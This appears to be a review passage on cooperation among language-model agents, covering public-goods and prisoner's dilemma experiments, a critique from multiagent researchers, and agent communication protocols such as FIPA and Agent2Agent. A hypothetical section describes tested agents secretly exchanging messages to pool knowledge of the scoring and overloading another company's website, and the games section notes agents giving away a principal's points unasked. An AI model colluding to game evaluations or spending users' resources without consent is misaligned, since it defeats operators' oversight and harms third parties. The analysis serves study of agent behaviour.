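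Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used a longer game, with seven agents and 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose between two groups, one of which let members reward or punish each other. It then decided how much to contribute to its group's fund. The fund multiplied contributions by 1.6, so in a group of seven an agent got back about 0.23 tokens for each token it put in. But if all seven contributed all their tokens, each got back 32.

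The instructions gave the agents no goal. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.71 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people had contributed in an earlier experiment. GPT-4o averaged 13.71, and the reasoning model o1-mini averaged 5.39, with 69 percent of its contributions at 5 tokens or fewer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that better reasoning does not by itself lead to cooperation and may undermine it.

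Their figures for another reasoning model, o3-mini, complicate this because its contributions rose with its reasoning setting, from 9.28 tokens at low to 11.07 at medium and 12.57 at high. The figure for the high setting comes from a single run and could be due to luck, but the results don't support the idea that reasoning makes a model selfish.

The agents also had to explain their decisions, but the explanations are a poor guide to motive. o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, which was correct for a group without rewards or punishments. Llama wrote that contributing all 20 tokens would maximise the fund's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". Counting only returns from the fund, that is wrong, because an agent loses about 0.77 tokens for each one it contributes. Llama also mentioned possible rewards from other members, which might have made up for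 the loss. If its explanation is accurate, the most generous model in the study contributed out of self-interest and may have miscalculated. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn against reading either kind of behaviour as evidence of intent or moral reasoning.

A model can also look selfish in one game and cooperative in another. DeepSeek-V3 contributed in only 23 of Li and Shirado's 100 trials, but it gave an average of 14.34 of its 20 tokens in the longer game, where other agents could reward it. We could not safely predict from either result alone how it would treat a stranger's request.

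### The prisoner's dilemma with newer models

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested more models than earlier experiments had, 25 from seven developers, in 38 games. His prisoner's dilemma lasts ten rounds, has the payoffs that Rosenschein and Genesereth used in 1985, and labels the moves with neutral letters instead of "cooperate" and "defect". The models played against each other and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat.

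| Model | Rounds in which it cooperated |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% |

For comparison, people cooperate about 37 percent of the time in single-round experiments. Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability. This weakens the case that reasoning reduced cooperation in the earlier studies. But the developer is only a rough predictor, since cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 percent among OpenAI's models and from 8.3 to 56.8 percent among Google's.

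A company that relies on its agent's good behaviour can therefore get a very different agent when it updates the underlying model. Affonso's own figures imply that defection would nearly double for a firm moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, from about 50 to 94 percent of rounds, although he writes that it would become 33 times more frequent.

The last round offers the best clue to why a model cooperates, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 percent of the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, so it seems to have cooperated for later rewards. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9 percent of last rounds. Affonso suggests it may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but he cannot rule out that it failed to think through what the last round means.

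That kind of cooperation is a loss for the principal, because defecting in the last round always earns more. If the points were the user's money, the agent would be giving some of it to a stranger without asking. However, models that cooperated often in the prisoner's dilemma did not ask for smaller shares when they bargained with other models in Affonso's games, so an agreeable model need not be a weak negotiator for its user.

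In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. They told each model beforehand whether its partner had a cooperative reputation, a competitive one or none. Some partners were generous, while others exploited cooperation as far as they could. After each round, the model also saw a picture of the partner's face, which could show joy, regret or anger.

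The first set of models, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, responded to a partner's reputation, face and strategy. They cooperated in 58.5 percent of rounds with partners of good reputation and 33.4 percent with those of bad reputation. They cooperated in 54.6 percent of rounds when the partner had a friendly face and 43.6 percent when the face was hostile. The partner's strategy generally had the largest effect. Newer models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) relied more on strategy and reputation, and used faces in a more limited way.

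De Melo and colleagues also had the models play a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does. Selfish and kind players should therefore both cooperate every time. The newer models almost always did, but the older ones sometimes defected even though it earned them less. Their defections in the prisoner's dilemma are therefore weak evidence of self-interest. They may have been reacting to a partner's bad reputation without working out which choice would earn them more.

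The newer models' choices are easier to interpret, though in the final round some kept cooperating and others regularly defected. De Melo and colleagues note that the two sets of models also differ in training data, size and safety training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

The models in these games don't act on anyone's behalf. When researchers assign a role, models tend to follow it. Bădică and colleagues describe simulations of people sharing a restaurant bill, in which researchers told agents to follow a strategy such as always cooperating or punishing defectors. The agents interpreted their strategies accurately. A designer can therefore get a cooperative or selfish agent by asking for one. The games without instructions matter mainly because users will often not say how their agent should treat other people's agents.

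### Cooperation at other people's expense

Researchers hope that agents will cooperate in the games, but in other settings cooperation among agents could harm the people around them. Suppose an operator tests many agents to find out what each can do alone, and the agents discover a way to exchange messages. If they pool what they learn about the scoring, each may score higher, but the operator can no longer trust the results. If they also overload another company's website while searching for answers, they harm that company too.

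Help of this kind would not require concern for the other agents. An agent that pursues only its own high score has good reason to trade information with others scored by the same system. The agents might equally treat the test as a shared task, like nodes in a distributed problem solver, and their messages could look the same either way. This would resemble what Hammond and colleagues call collusion, except that these agents are supposed to be isolated rather than competing.

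The designers of the Contract Net could predict what their nodes would share and with whom because they had written the messages. A language model's tendency to help can extend to any agent able to contact it. An operator who wants agents to work separately has to enforce the separation, because the operator cannot assume that the agents have no reason to communicate.

### The complaint from multiagent researchers

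Researchers who had spent decades on such questions felt that the builders of language-model agents were ignoring their work. In a 2025 paper, La Malfa and colleagues criticize the builders for borrowing the term "multiagent systems" without the ideas behind it. Two of the co-authors, Michael Wooldridge and Michael Luck, had taken part in the 1990s argument over compliance and autonomy. In slides for a conference talk on the paper, they and their colleagues describe cooperation among language-model agents as "often scripted or orchestrated", meaning that it comes from a central program or a prompt rather than from agents that negotiate or reason about each other's intentions.

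La Malfa and colleagues support the charge with counts of published papers. They found only 22 on agents that act asynchronously, each working at its own pace and able to receive messages at any time, while one list of papers on language-model agents has more than 1,400 entries. Lesser's group had tested its vehicle-monitoring network with lost and delayed messages in the 1980s. La Malfa and colleagues also found that only a few of more than 60 papers on behaviour that emerges in groups of agents defined a way to measure it. They cite a survey in which 37 percent of failures in multiagent systems came from poor coordination or misalignment between agents.

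Dignum and Dignum make a similar complaint and compare the two bodies of work topic by topic. In their view, current agents have no models of trust or reputation and do not negotiate, and their designers rarely use mechanism design. They partly blame their own multiagent community, which they write "has failed to communicate and leverage their own work".

Some of this criticism is too sweeping. Agents in GovSim spent most of their conversations negotiating, and De Melo and colleagues built their experiment around reputation. These researchers drew on economics and psychology, which have long studied cooperation. The complaint that they overlook earlier multiagent research is better supported. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite about two dozen works on public goods, punishment and shared resources among people, but nothing by Sen, Castelfranchi, Jennings or Rosenschein, although Sen had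 mixed selfish and helpful agents in one group nearly thirty years earlier. The Cooperative AI Foundation helped fund the study, so even work supported by the Cooperative AI field can overlook earlier multiagent research.

Whether anything was lost depends on what the older work offered. The language agents use to ask each other for help is a good test.

### What "request" and "agree" commit an agent to

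In the 1990s, multiagent researchers designed formal languages for messages between agents. They based these languages on speech act theory, in which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle treated utterances as actions. For example, "The window is open" can be a report, a warning or a request to close it. The best-known languages were KQML and its successor from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA). Each message begins with a word that names the act, such as "inform" or "request", so the receiver does not have to guess which act is meant. In Bădică and colleagues' example, a buyer's agent sends a shop's agent a "request" for the price of item 66A.

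The FIPA language does not assume benevolence, since an agent can understand a request and still decline it. The receiver may answer "refuse" or "agree", and by agreeing it tells the sender that it intends to carry out the action. In the standard exchange, it must later report that it has finished or failed. This requirement to report is a smaller version of the duty to inform that Levesque and colleagues gave the drivers in their convoy.

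A buyer's language-model agent might write to a shop's agent, "Find out how much item 66A costs!" The shop's agent will probably understand, but it has to work out whether to look the price up or ask a supplier. Dignum and Dignum point out that older agent communication languages had different types of request for these two cases. If the shop's agent answers, "Sure, I'll look into it," the buyer's agent cannot tell whether this is a promise or just a polite phrase. An agent trained to be helpful may also start on the task without considering whether it should agree.

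Newer protocols restore some structure. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools such as search engines and databases. A server lists its tools, runs the one an agent requests and returns the result. The protocol has no step for agreeing to a request and needs none, because a tool has no goals of its own. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different companies hand each other tasks and track their status, for instance as submitted, working, completed or rejected. "Rejected" corresponds to FIPA's "refuse", but "working" describes only progress, so any promise the agent has made is in the text of its messages or in a contract between the companies.

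The complaint is largely justified in this case. The new protocols deliver requests and results well, but they leave out the part of the old standard that defined what an agent had committed to do. That part matters most between agents with different principals, where one agent may base its plans on what the other has promised.

The loss is smaller than it may seem, because FIPA's definition relied on an intention that no other agent could inspect. A dishonest shop's agent could send "agree" and deliver nothing. The standard made clear what the agent had promised, but whether the agent kept the promise still depended on good will, reputation or enforcement, as it had with the binding deals of 1985.

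### Why the old methods did not spread

With the older languages, two agents could also exchange messages only if their designers had agreed beforehand on a shared vocabulary that defined every item and action. Bădică and colleagues call such systems brittle because an agent cannot handle a request outside its vocabulary. They describe the attempt to standardise multiagent systems through FIPA as a failure. Language models can discuss unfamiliar requests and clear up misunderstandings as they arise, so strangers' agents can at least start a conversation.

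The same limitation affected goals and knowledge. Dignum and Dignum accept that traditional agents were controllable but limited, since people had to add all of the agents' intelligence by hand. Earlier robots and nodes helped or refused correctly in situations their designers had foreseen, usually in closed settings such as a simulated road or a building with known robots. A language model trained on accounts of millions of human dealings can respond to nearly anything, though not always as its user would want.

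Companies that sell tools for building agents also reply, according to La Malfa and colleagues, that most applications do not need agents with social skills because a central program can tell each agent what to do. That is reasonable for a team with a single operator, as it was in distributed problem solving, but not for an agent that has to deal with one that somebody else controls.

Some researchers are trying to combine the two approaches. The Agora protocol lets language-model agents use structured messages for routine exchanges and ordinary language for the rest. Bădică and colleagues think such proposals are at a very early stage and doubt that they will be widely accepted, given what happened to FIPA. Dignum and Dignum would keep a traditional agent in charge of goals and use a language model for the practical details, so that the agent can check whether the model has done what was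 intended.

The older multiagent research also suggests whose requests an agent should grant. It described organisations in terms of roles, each with its own duties and permissions. In Dignum and Dignum's example, a boss can ask a secretary to bring coffee to a meeting but not to the boss's home. An agent with such a role would do what its own principal asked within its job, answer certain questions from outsiders, and refuse all other requests. But people break rules for good reasons, as when a driver speeds to get a woman in labour to hospital, and a designer who writes the rules by hand has to foresee these exceptions. Dignum and Dignum doubt that language models will learn these exceptions reliably either, because they are rare and varied, and because the training data come mainly from Western societies, whose values others may not share.
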